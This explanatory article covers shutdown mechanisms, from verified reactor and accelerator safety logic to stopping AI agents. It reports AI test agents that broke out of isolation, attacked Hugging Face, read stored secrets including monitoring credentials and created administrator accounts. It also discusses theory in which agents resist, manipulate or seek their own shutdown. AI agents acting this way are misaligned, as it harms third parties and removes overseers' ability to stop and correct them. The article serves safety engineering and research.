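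The regulator concluded that the software was safe and granted a conditional licence in 1990. It allowed no changes to the shutdown software, because checking a change might have meant repeating the entire exercise. It also required Ontario Hydro to redesign the software to make it easier to maintain.

Participants disagree about whether the effort was worthwhile. Kelly mentions coding errors but does not count them, and he thinks the money bought "no increase in safety". Wassyng and colleagues, two of whom had worked as consultants to the company, consider the method largely successful, though they accept that checking finished software was much harder than it needed to be. The regulator had been unable to judge whether the software was safe. The tables gave it grounds for a decision, though Kelly may be right that the software was no safer afterwards.

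For the redesign in the 1990s, engineers checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, which made each comparison smaller. The regulator chose which part of the result to audit only after the developers had finished, so they could not prepare that part specially.

### Finnish reactors: faults that tests had missed

Since 2008, the Finnish research centre VTT has used model checking on control logic for nuclear plants. *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) reports that by 2020 VTT had found 66 confirmed design issues, some of which led to redesign. At the Loviisa plant, this included changes to the system that trips the reactor. The following categories overlap, so one issue can count in several rows.

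| Kind of issue | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment acts when it should not | 22 | 33% |
| The fault depends on timing within milliseconds | 20 | 30% |
| An operator does something wrong or at the wrong moment | 18 | 27% |
| Several control systems interact badly | 8 | 12% |
| The logic freezes permanently | 5 | 8% |

*Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), a doctoral thesis based on Pakonen's papers, put VTT's total at more than a hundred issues, including some in railway systems.

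Pakonen's web page *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking*, updated in May 2026, presents 22 of these issues in simplified form. One closely resembles the motor. A function should switch off when its ON signal ends, but if ON and STOP are both present and end in the same processing cycle, the logic misses the change and the function stays active. In another, a trip condition already present when the controller starts does not cause a trip, because a memory element begins in the wrong state.

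Other examples involve several people or machines. In one system, an operator was supposed to be able to disconnect only one of three redundant subsystems at a time, but could disconnect all three by turning one switch off at exactly the moment the next went on. On a railway, a controller could go offline while maintenance staff moved a set of points by hand, then come back online with its old record of the points' position and keep them locked.

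Testers are unlikely to try such sequences, and there are too many possibilities to try them all. One of the models had 66 trillion reachable states. Checking them one by one, at a million per second, would take about two years, but the model checker took 5 to 15 seconds.

The Finnish nuclear regulator commissioned some of this work and regards model checking as very effective at finding defects that tests could not practically reveal. The number of issues is a poor measure of how dangerous the plants were, because VTT assessed the possible effects as ranging from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function, and many of the sequences were unlikely. The figures also don't give a fault rate, because Pakonen does not report how many functions passed without an issue.

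### CERN: sixteen proofs in 41 seconds

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, developed the tool PLCverif to check programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run machinery. In *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022), Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used it on the system that protects people from the beam of the SPS accelerator. The system stops the beam if it detects a hazard, such as an open door, and prevents access while the beam is on. Its design document contained 106 formulas for 29 program modules.

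One module checks whether the doors, emergency handles and access points are in a safe condition. Its inputs and settings allow about 5 × 10^555 combinations. PLCverif took 41 seconds to prove 16 versions of the safety rule, one for each group of protective devices.

In another module the tool found several mismatches, and the researchers describe two. The document's formula for switching to beam operation was missing a variable. The program had the wrong conditions for releasing an access key, which the engineers corrected before the system went into service. Each of these checks took less than three minutes, so staff can repeat them after every change, whereas Darlington's regulator had to forbid changes.

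*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego et al., 2025) describes the newest published application, a personnel access system at the German accelerator laboratory GSI. GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team programmed the system and another checked it. They corrected the mismatches they found, but the paper does not give a number. It also reports that incomplete requirements were the most common problem across several CERN projects. In those cases the program behaved as the engineers intended, but the document did not describe that behaviour correctly. A typical omission was which of two conflicting requests had priority.

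Fernández and colleagues found some SPS modules too large for PLCverif to check. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) adds that PLCverif's main search method looks only a limited number of steps ahead, and that its unlimited method struggles with timers and counters. The paper presents a rival tool, but its criticism matters for shutdown logic, which often uses timers.

### Learning the logic from the device

Engineers who have a device but not its program can try to learn a model of it by sending it sequences of inputs and recording the outputs. They propose a set of states that would explain the outputs, use it to predict the response to new sequences, and revise it whenever a prediction fails. Researchers call this automata learning.

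Suppose an engineer receives the motor controller without any documents. With the selector on and the stop button out, the motor runs. After she presses and releases the stop button, both controls are back in their original positions, but the motor stays off. The controller must be storing some state, which is the latch. Testing a system this way can reveal states that its manual leaves out.

The CERN team needed a related method at GSI because the program used ready-made Siemens blocks whose code is hidden. One, ESTOP1, is for emergency stops, and another, FDBACK, checks whether equipment has followed a command and raises an error if confirmation does not arrive in time. The team read the documentation for FDBACK, set its inputs by hand in a simulator and recorded the outputs. They then wrote about 100 lines of code to imitate the block and used PLCverif to confirm that the imitation matched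 six tables of 25 processing cycles each.

This shows that the imitation is correct for what Lopez-Miguel and colleagues call "all the simulated scenarios". At 100 to 200 milliseconds a cycle, the tables cover less than a minute of operation. The team also chose the scenarios from the documentation, so they could easily have missed behaviour that Siemens had not documented. And they tested a simulator, which may differ from a physical controller.

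Even an automated search cannot find behaviour it never triggers. If a controller has four buttons and a hidden function that responds to one sequence of ten presses, trying all of the roughly one million sequences at five seconds each would take about two months. A function that depends on the date or on the machine standing still for several weeks, like the train locks the Polish researchers reported, might not appear at all. An inspector needs access to the program to rule out such functions.

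### What a correct proof can miss

A proof shows only that the logic satisfies the specified rules, which may be incomplete. A motor that never runs would satisfy the rule about restarting, so the specification also has to require that the motor can start. Other omissions can be harder to notice. A model checker could have correctly proved that Chernobyl's emergency button sent the rods into the core. To check whether the descending rods slowed the reaction, the model would also have had to include the reactor's physics.

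Wiring is usually outside the model too. The program reads an input called "stop", and the proof assumes that the stop button is connected to it. Timing can cause a similar problem. The SPS controllers run their safety program every 300 milliseconds, so they may miss a signal that comes and goes between two readings. Kelly complains that the comparison at Darlington ignored timing, the compiler that translated the code for the computer, and the basic software (the kernel) on which the program ran. The checking tool may also contain errors.

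Hardware failures are difficult to include in a model because they multiply the number of states. Pakonen says VTT's commercial projects had examined logic as if it operated "in a vacuum". *Model-Checking Detailed Fault-Tolerant Nuclear Power Plant Safety Functions* (Buzhinsky and Pakonen, 2019) presents a way to include failures of components and communications, after earlier attempts had produced models too large to check. In VTT's experiments, adding one hardware failure at a time required almost no extra computation, but covering every combination of failures would be much harder.

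Model checkers are better at representing what people do than why they do it. They can simulate button presses in any order and at any time, which is how VTT found so many faults involving operators. But a model that represents a pilot only by switch positions would give no reason to expect the crew of flight 302 to turn the motor back on.

| Method | What engineers compare | Fault in the motor it could miss |
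|---|---|---|
| Function tables | The code and its requirements | The compiler translates a line wrongly |
| Model checking | A model of the logic and a set of rules | The stop button is wired to the wrong input |
| Learning by probing | A device and a model inferred from it | The motor restarts only after a week |
| Fault injection | The reaction to a chosen fault and the required reaction | A fault nobody chose |
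| Site test | The installed machine and its procedure | A rare sequence nobody tried |

### Breaking the system on purpose

In fault injection, engineers introduce a fault to see how the system reacts. They can do this in a model, as VTT did, or on the equipment, for example by disconnecting a sensor, removing a circuit card or corrupting a message.

An engineer might start by disconnecting the stop button's wire while the motor is running. If the design is fail-safe, the motor should stop. Next she could jam the reset button in, press and release stop, and turn the selector off and then on again. The motor starts although nobody has deliberately reset it, because the jammed button sends a constant reset signal that clears the latch as soon as the selector is off. The earlier proof relied on the assumption that every reset signal came from a person. Accepting a reset only when the button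 is released, as ISO 13849-1 specifies, would prevent this restart.

Some injected faults can damage equipment or create the danger the shutdown function is meant to prevent. Engineers may have to inject these faults in a factory or on a simulator, where the wiring and load can differ from those on site.

A test on the installed machine is therefore still necessary. But once a model checker has covered the combinations of inputs, the testers can concentrate on the assumptions behind the proof: that each button is connected to the right input, that the motor's switch opens, that the controller contains the version of the program that the engineers checked, and that the motor stops quickly enough under full load.

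Besides proofs, regulators place heavy emphasis on testing, systematic inspection, standardised processes and qualified people, according to Asmis, who worked with Parnas on the assessment method. At CERN, access control experts tested the SPS protection system in a laboratory as well as checking its logic. Proofs and tests need repeating at different times. A new version of the program needs a new proof. If an electrician replaces the stop button, the proof still holds, but the system needs testing again because the new button may have been connected to the wrong terminal.

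## What has to stop when an AI agent is stopped

An AI agent is a model run in a loop with tools. Its parts often run on computers belonging to several companies, and an engineer can't stop them all by cutting one electrical supply, as they could with a motor. A shutdown procedure therefore has to list the parts before it describes how to stop them.

Suppose the department store uses an agent to reorder stock. A program called the agent loop sends the model text containing the task, the stock figures and the results so far. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to order 200 umbrellas. The loop carries out the request, adds the supplier's answer to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the task is finished.

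### The parts of a running agent

| Part | In the store's agent | What ending it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | An AI company's computers, which run the model | The loop gets no more replies | The loop, which may keep trying or switch to another model |
| Agent loop | A program on the store's rented servers | The agent takes no new steps | Child agents, and saved notes from which a new loop can continue |
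| Child agents | Agents that the first one launched to compare prices | Their tasks end | Any agents that they launched in turn |
| Scheduled jobs | A timer that starts a stock check at 6 a.m. | No new check starts | Checks already under way |
| Credentials | Passwords and digital keys for email, payments and suppliers' websites | Other systems refuse new logins | Sessions already open, and any accounts the agent has created |
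| Actions already sent | Orders, emails and payments | Cancelling them undoes some of their effects | Goods on the road and emails that people have read |
| Stored weights | The files of numbers that make up the model | No new server can load the model from them | Servers that have already loaded it |
| Copies held by others | Weights that someone else has downloaded or stolen | Only that copy stops | Every other copy |

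No single person or company can stop all of these. The store's administrator controls the loop, the child agents, the timer and the passwords. The AI company controls the model server and its own copy of the weights. Only the suppliers can cancel an order they have accepted. A shutdown procedure for the whole agent therefore needs telephone numbers for the AI company and the suppliers, as well as the commands the administrator can run.

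Every step of the agent depends on the model server, so stopping the server may seem the most thorough option, but it would probably also stop the agents of thousands of other customers. The AI company could instead block only the store's account. This is much less disruptive, but it works only if the loop has no second account to fall back on.

### A supervisor that replaces the ended process

A buyer notices that the agent has ordered 20,000 umbrellas instead of 200. An administrator ends the agent loop, and her screen lists it as stopped. Because the loop has ended, a software supervisor starts a new one five seconds later. The new loop reads the saved task list, finds no confirmation of the order and sends it again, bringing the total to 40,000 umbrellas.

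Supervisors, like watchdog timers, cannot always distinguish a deliberate stop from a crash. Many supervisors have their own command for stopping a process permanently, but an administrator in a hurry may not use it, or may not know that a supervisor is running.

Ending processes faster is not a reliable solution. Suppose the store has 20 agent loops, the administrator ends one every two seconds, and the supervisor replaces each one ten seconds after it ends. When she ends the twentieth, 15 are already running again. However long she continues, she will never have more than about five stopped at once.

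She can avoid this by stopping things in a different order:

1. Suspend the supervisor and the scheduled jobs. In many data centres the supervisor works from a stored number of copies that should be running, so the administrator sets that number to zero. If a second supervisor watches the first, she has to start with the second.
2. Revoke the credentials. A process that she overlooks in the next step can then do much less harm. Some systems accept a digital key until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it, so a key issued for an hour at 9:55 might work until 10:55. She may have to ask the owners of those systems to close the open sessions.
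3. End the processes, including child agents and any tools still running. She should keep the logs and saved notes for the investigation, but move them where a new agent cannot read them.
4. Confirm from outside. The suppliers' login records and the AI company's count of requests should show no activity from the agent. She has to watch for longer than the agent's longest normal pause, because ten quiet minutes prove little about an agent that acts once an hour.
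5. Hold any restart behind a named person's approval. As with a watchdog timer, this requires a record of the stop that survives a reboot.

The agent can keep placing orders while the administrator deals with the supervisor. If each minute of orders is expensive, she could revoke the credentials first. But a replacement loop may fetch new ones as it starts, so she would still have to suspend the supervisor soon afterwards. A script could perform the first three steps within seconds, so suspending the supervisor first would add little delay. The script would need regular testing, because it may have no effect after the supervisor changes.

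Suspending a supervisor also affects any other programs it looks after. If the store's payment system crashed during the stop, nothing would restart it. Giving the agents their own supervisor avoids this problem.

### The four claims, applied to the store's agent

A stop button in the agent's chat window might end only the loop and leave the child agents running. The claim that the command takes effect would then be true only of the loop, so the manual should state which parts the button stops.

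Whether it is safe to stop an agent depends on what it was doing. If it has cancelled a store's contract for baby formula with one supplier and not yet signed with another, stopping it means the store will run out of formula in a few days. The store could let the agent finish its current transaction before stopping, much as a category 1 stop lets a machine brake under power. But this relies on the agent to behave properly after someone has decided that it isn't. It is safer to stop the agent at once and give a member of staff a list of unfinished transactions. The list should come from the suppliers' records as well as the agent's notes, because the notes may be wrong.

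The administrator's screen is an example of the third claim failing. The screen correctly listed the loop she had ended as stopped, but she wanted to know whether the agent was still buying umbrellas, which only the suppliers could tell her.

The agent stays off only if the supervisor, the timer and everyone with access to the start command do not restart it. Approval by a named person helps because a busy colleague cannot assume that somebody else has checked. The store needs a deputy for when that person is on holiday, or staff will find a way around the approval.

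All of this assumes that the agent doesn't react to being stopped. Some models may react when they expect to be shut down, which would make the first and third claims less reliable.

### What developers document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers had made public about 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates. Each agent could act with limited supervision, was available to the public and had either many users or a prominent developer. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using documents, websites, demonstrations and published papers up to the end of 2025. At least one other researcher reviewed each entry. The developers then had four weeks to send corrections, but only four companies gave substantive comments.

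Eight of the fields concerned safety, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56 percent. The share of entries without information was highest for agents that automate business tasks (66 percent) and lowest for chat applications (44 percent). Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

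Stopping was somewhat better documented. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. The researchers single out four that run autonomously but had none: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all of its agents at once or withdraw an agent from use altogether. This could make staff hesitate, as at Knight Capital.

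Two of the five agents that operate a web browser, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and getting the result. Twelve of the 30 agents either didn't let users monitor their use or only notified them when they reached a limit. An owner may therefore have trouble knowing when and how to stop an agent.

The index is an audit of documents. The researchers explored some agents' interfaces through accounts and demonstrations but did not test how the agents behaved. An agent for which they found no information may still have a working stop button, and any of the 20 documented stops may fail to reach child agents or scheduled jobs. The figure of 20 is best read as the number of agents for which someone could begin to check the four claims. Products change quickly, so some entries have probably gone out of date since the end of 2025.

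Another difficulty is that no single organisation has clear responsibility for most agents, according to the AI Agent Index website. One company supplies the model, a second supplies the platform, and a business customer sets up the agent. HubSpot, for example, uses OpenAI's models. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between several companies' models, so if one of those companies blocked an agent, that might not stop it for long.

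### Hugging Face: eight and a half days

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Most of the times below come from the technical report on the incident that OpenAI published in August.

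| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since agents first obtained Hugging Face data |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to the evaluation and advise that it need not stop | |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline | |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain data from a Hugging Face production server | 0 |
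| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access | 2 days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it | 5 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert | 8 days 7 hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation runs | 8 days 13 hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack | 9 days |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | 14 days |
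| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a related model version it had missed | 18 days |

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the date of Hugging Face's own response, based on that company's report. Hugging Face dates the first action it recovered to 02:28 on 9 July, on a computer outside its production systems. OpenAI began its halt more than ten and a half days later.

The halt came after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face cut off access the next day.

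OpenAI began stopping the runs before it knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July it had asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. The alert of 19 July justified a halt without that knowledge.

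Even so, the halt did not begin until five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these included sensor credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool, which is a good reason to use a system the agent cannot reach to confirm a stop.

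The longest delay began on 27 June, when responders knew which evaluation had caused the alert and let it continue. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. After the second alert, it took the affected service offline, cancelled agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it had found. But the managers in charge of incident response did not yet understand why the agents' communication with one another mattered, and the evaluations resumed two days later. The fifth step of the ordered stop, approval by a named person, would have helped only if that person had known about the communication.

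The halt took ten days because OpenAI had to shut down many separate parts. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six groups of processes that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had made for themselves. Cancelling only the credentials OpenAI had issued would have left those accounts in place. Later that day, OpenAI blocked the evaluation from starting. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, but six days later OpenAI found another version still in use.

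These response times come from OpenAI's own account. METR did not examine the company's investigation or improvement plans, or see the company's report before publication. Even the number of agents that OpenAI had launched is uncertain. METR reported tens of thousands, but its president told a Senate hearing on 30 September that there were about 10,000, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

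The problem is not unique to OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during testing, Axios reports.

### Automatic shutdown, still in development

According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, OpenAI told members of Congress in a letter dated 2 September that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". The company also promised closer monitoring of the tools that models use. It did not include the attack log that lawmakers had requested, a refusal that Representative Greg Casar called "deeply concerning".

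According to the August report, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying behaviour. If the alert is severe and staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company was also working on a way to end an evaluation when nobody answers an alert, and on a tool to halt all evaluations of a chosen type. *Digital Trends' OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’ after an AI escaped its test* adds that OpenAI eventually wants its monitors to shut down activity automatically.

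If both half-hour targets are met, a pause would begin within about an hour of a severe alert, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. The change in the default may matter even more, because staff who needed a reason to stop the evaluation on 27 June would need a reason to let it continue under the new rule. But the rule would have stopped that run only if someone had classified the alert as severe.

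OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company made the estimate after studying the incident closely. A fairer test would use incidents that the people who built the monitors had never seen.

False alarms are a minor problem in an internal evaluation, because staff can repeat the run, but they are a serious problem for a service that hospitals or banks depend on. An automatic stop has to run on systems that the agents cannot alter, or a serious break-in could disable it just when it is needed.

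The most recent dispute is about restarting. On 31 October, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI to keep its models paused until independent oversight exists. Under the ordered stop described above, the named person who approves a restart could work for the company. The lawmakers' request implies that this is not enough, because someone inside the company may be under pressure to resume. An outsider would be freer to refuse, but would need enough access to judge whether the problem was fixed.

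### One operator's data centres and everyone else's computers

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) covers both easy and hard cases of emergency shutdown. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours preparing for a halt to dangerous AI development. They think shutting down an AI system that runs only in data centres is "relatively technically straightforward". The operator controls the servers, the network and the credentials. If software commands fail, staff can disconnect the network or cut the power, including power from batteries and generators.

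The Hugging Face incident partly supports this view. The agents had used accounts and computers at other companies, but they depended on models running at OpenAI, so OpenAI could stop them without anyone else's permission. Files the agents had left elsewhere had to be removed separately. A straightforward shutdown can still be slow, since OpenAI took ten days to find everything on its own systems.

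A large model's size also helps the operator find copies of it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A powerful home graphics card might have 24 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 42 such cards just to hold the weights. Anyone running a copy therefore probably needs a data centre, which is relatively easy to find.

Smaller models are much harder to contain. One with 20 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 10 gigabytes and fits on a single card. Barnett and colleagues think a system that had spread across personal computers would be much more difficult to stop, and they are unsure whether it is possible. They suggest further research on options including shutting down parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses. Such measures might stop the AI system, but they could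 also leave hospitals without power, which would make it hard to defend the claim that the stopped condition is safe.

This problem can arise even when a system doesn't spread by itself. Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. This lets outside researchers study the models and means users don't depend on one company's servers. But if a developer later discovers a danger, it can only shut down its own servers, remove the files from its website and ask other people to stop running the model. It can't shut down copies on other people's computers, and a version with better safeguards replaces those copies only if their owners install it.

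Large hosting companies could still refuse to run a dangerous open model, which would probably stop much of its use, but preventing the rest is harder. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to monitoring or restricting chips in data centres, or to limiting the release of open models. They give their lowest rating for technical readiness to controls on personal computers and to models that run only on particular hardware. They describe these ratings as preliminary, but the difference follows from who holds the equipment. Once someone has downloaded a model's published weights, its developer can no longer promise a complete stop.

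## When the system can respond to being stopped

Unlike a valve, an AI agent might react to a plan to shut it down, because its next action depends on the text it has received, which may include a message about the shutdown. Process supervisors and watchdog timers can also undo a stop, but they follow a fixed rule, so an administrator who knows the rule can disable them first. An agent that can work out how a shutdown would affect its task may respond in ways its developers did not foresee.

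The agent could have a reason to delay its shutdown without fearing death. Suppose the department store's agent chooses whichever action it expects to keep the most products in stock. It can't order anything once it is off, so delaying its shutdown would help it meet its target. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers often say that such an agent prefers to stay on, which means only that its method of choosing ranks that outcome higher. Most of the theory assumes that an agent always picks the option with the highest expected score, which today's language models may do only roughly.

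### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study when a robot would leave its off switch working. In their game, the robot is considering an action but does not know whether the action would benefit the human it serves. It can act immediately, bypassing her; propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth 10 with a probability of 0.8 and −20 with a probability of 0.2:

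- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- Deferring to a human who never errs: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring is worth twice as much because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot therefore gains by keeping its off switch working, even though nobody programmed it to value the switch. The researchers prove that deferring to a faultless human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

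Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20, or 8 − 12*e*.

| Human's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 |
| 33.3% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |

The advantage of deferring to a human disappears when the human errs one third of the time. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. A robot that put the chance of its action being good at 99 percent would bypass any human who erred more than about 2 percent of the time, and a completely certain robot would bypass anyone who ever erred. Bypassing the human can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a robot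 that is confident and wrong would also bypass a competent adult.

The result requires that the robot aim at the human's benefit, that she know whether the action is good, and that waiting carry no penalty. With a penalty of 1, deferring would lose its advantage at an error rate of one quarter. She also has to be the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Otherwise, as the researchers acknowledge, the robot might disable the switch, learn more by other means and then decide for itself.

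Designers could try to make the robot less certain, but a robot that is too unsure of its task is less useful. The researchers found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. Uncertainty may still be necessary, because *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when the human is fallible, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

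In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already made the more basic objection that a system can be uncertain about the wrong question. Suppose its programmers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging.

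### Neither resisting nor seeking a stop

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to correct it, including by switching it off. They set five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and so should any agents it creates. It should not prevent anyone from pressing the button, and it should not press it or get someone else to press it. Otherwise it should do its job.

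Rewarding the agent for shutting down does not meet these requirements, because the reward is hard to set. Suppose the agent expects to score 10 if it keeps working. If shutting down scores 2, it gains by keeping people away from the button, and if shutting down scores 15, it gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. A score of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the score the agent expects from working changes.

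A technique called utility indifference keeps the two scores equal. Whenever the agent's expected score changes, the programmers' formula adjusts the shutdown score to match what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. The agent then won't give up any score to make a press more or less likely.

A system that is indifferent to being shut down has no incentive to keep its shutdown button working. If it writes software for a fleet of construction machines, it has no reason to spend even a second making them obey the shutdown command. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises the possibility that such a system could find another use for the button's parts, which would give it a slight reason to dismantle the button.

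Utility indifference can also reward strange plans. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only after heads, when the agent scores 10. The formula makes a press worth as much as no press, so a press also scores 10, and the whole plan is worth 10. The agent therefore builds the arm and shuts itself down half the time. Soares and colleagues suggest that calculating the expected score differently might fix this, but they think the agent's neglect of the button is a harder problem.

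They also doubt that shutting down is easy to define. If an agent is putting up a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the half-built structure would require parts of the agent to keep running for days. When they wrote, no proposal met all five requirements. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) still describes corrigibility as an open problem.

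### Learning from interruptions

A system that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without planning to. Suppose a delivery robot scores 10 for a trip along a short corridor and 7 for a longer route. Staff halt half of its trips along the corridor because children play there, and a halted trip scores 0. Trips along the corridor now average 5, so the robot learns to take the longer route. That may be acceptable, but if the robot could score more by blocking its stop button, it might learn to do that instead.

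In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, proposed a remedy called safe interruptibility. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), it changes how the system learns so that the system does not learn to prevent interruptions. The method treats an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's choices. Some learning algorithms can estimate the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, whatever actually follows. A robot using such an algorithm would still value the corridor at 10 however often staff stopped it there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that if the frequency of interruptions is limited, these algorithms learn the same behaviour as they would without interruptions.

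This prevents interruptions from distorting what the robot learns. It does not deal with an agent that has read about its off switch and works out the consequences of a shutdown before anyone has interrupted it.

### Thornley's argument

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2024 that the difficulty goes beyond any particular scoring formula. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out his argument and then criticises it. Thornley considers an agent that can change the chance of someone pressing its shutdown button. Suppose the chance is 50 percent if the agent does nothing, and the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 2.

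| Agent's choice | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 6 |
| Try to prevent a press | 10% | 9.2 |
| Try to cause a press | 90% | 2.8 |

An agent that prefers staying on will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, while one that prefers shutting down will try to get it pressed. The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes, and an agent that is good at its job will usually prefer one. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which the qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

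Thornley makes six assumptions. Five are standard in decision theory, for example that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the consequences of interfering with the button, not about the act itself. An agent that disliked interfering by more than 3.2 points would leave the button alone in this example, but to always leave it alone, its dislike would have to outweigh the gain in every situation. Thornley argues that such an aversion would be hard to train.

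Thorstad objects that the argument leaves out the human's request. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to stay on until someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thorstad concludes that Thornley's theorem shows that agents would resist a shutdown meant to prevent a catastrophe only if we also assume that they are badly confused about human preferences or care little about them.

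This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a prediction, but it is less reassuring to someone designing a kill switch. People need the switch most when training has given an agent the wrong aims, and such an agent may also give too little weight to their requests.

Some researchers, starting from Thornley's argument, have tried to build agents that have no preference between a shorter and a longer run. In small grid games, they have trained agents that choose at random how long the game lasts and collect nearly as many coins as possible in that time. The drawback, Thorstad points out, is that if pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five, these agents press it only about half the time, however many coins they could collect in the extra steps.

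### An AI that aims to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses an idea that deliberately drops one of the five requirements. Developers would give the AI the main goal of shutting itself down, with useful work as its second choice. They would also put the shutdown button out of reach of any AI that was not dangerously capable. An AI too weak to reach the button would do its work instead, whereas a dangerous one would reach it and switch itself off, much as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

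The AI, whose goal is to be shut down, would run inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The outer one would be as strong as possible. The inner one would be deliberately weak, with the shutdown button just outside it, and any worrying ability should give the AI a way to get out. For example, the developers could set up a website that shuts the AI down if it visits, so that an AI that gained open internet access could immediately achieve its goal.

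Conitzer lists many ways this could fail. The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. It might spend its time looking for the button instead of working. It might fail to reach the button for years, then suddenly succeed after people have come to depend on it. Training might also produce an AI that only appears to have the intended goal.

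He sketches an informal proof that the method would keep people from ever creating a dangerous AI, but it needs four strong assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, a lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
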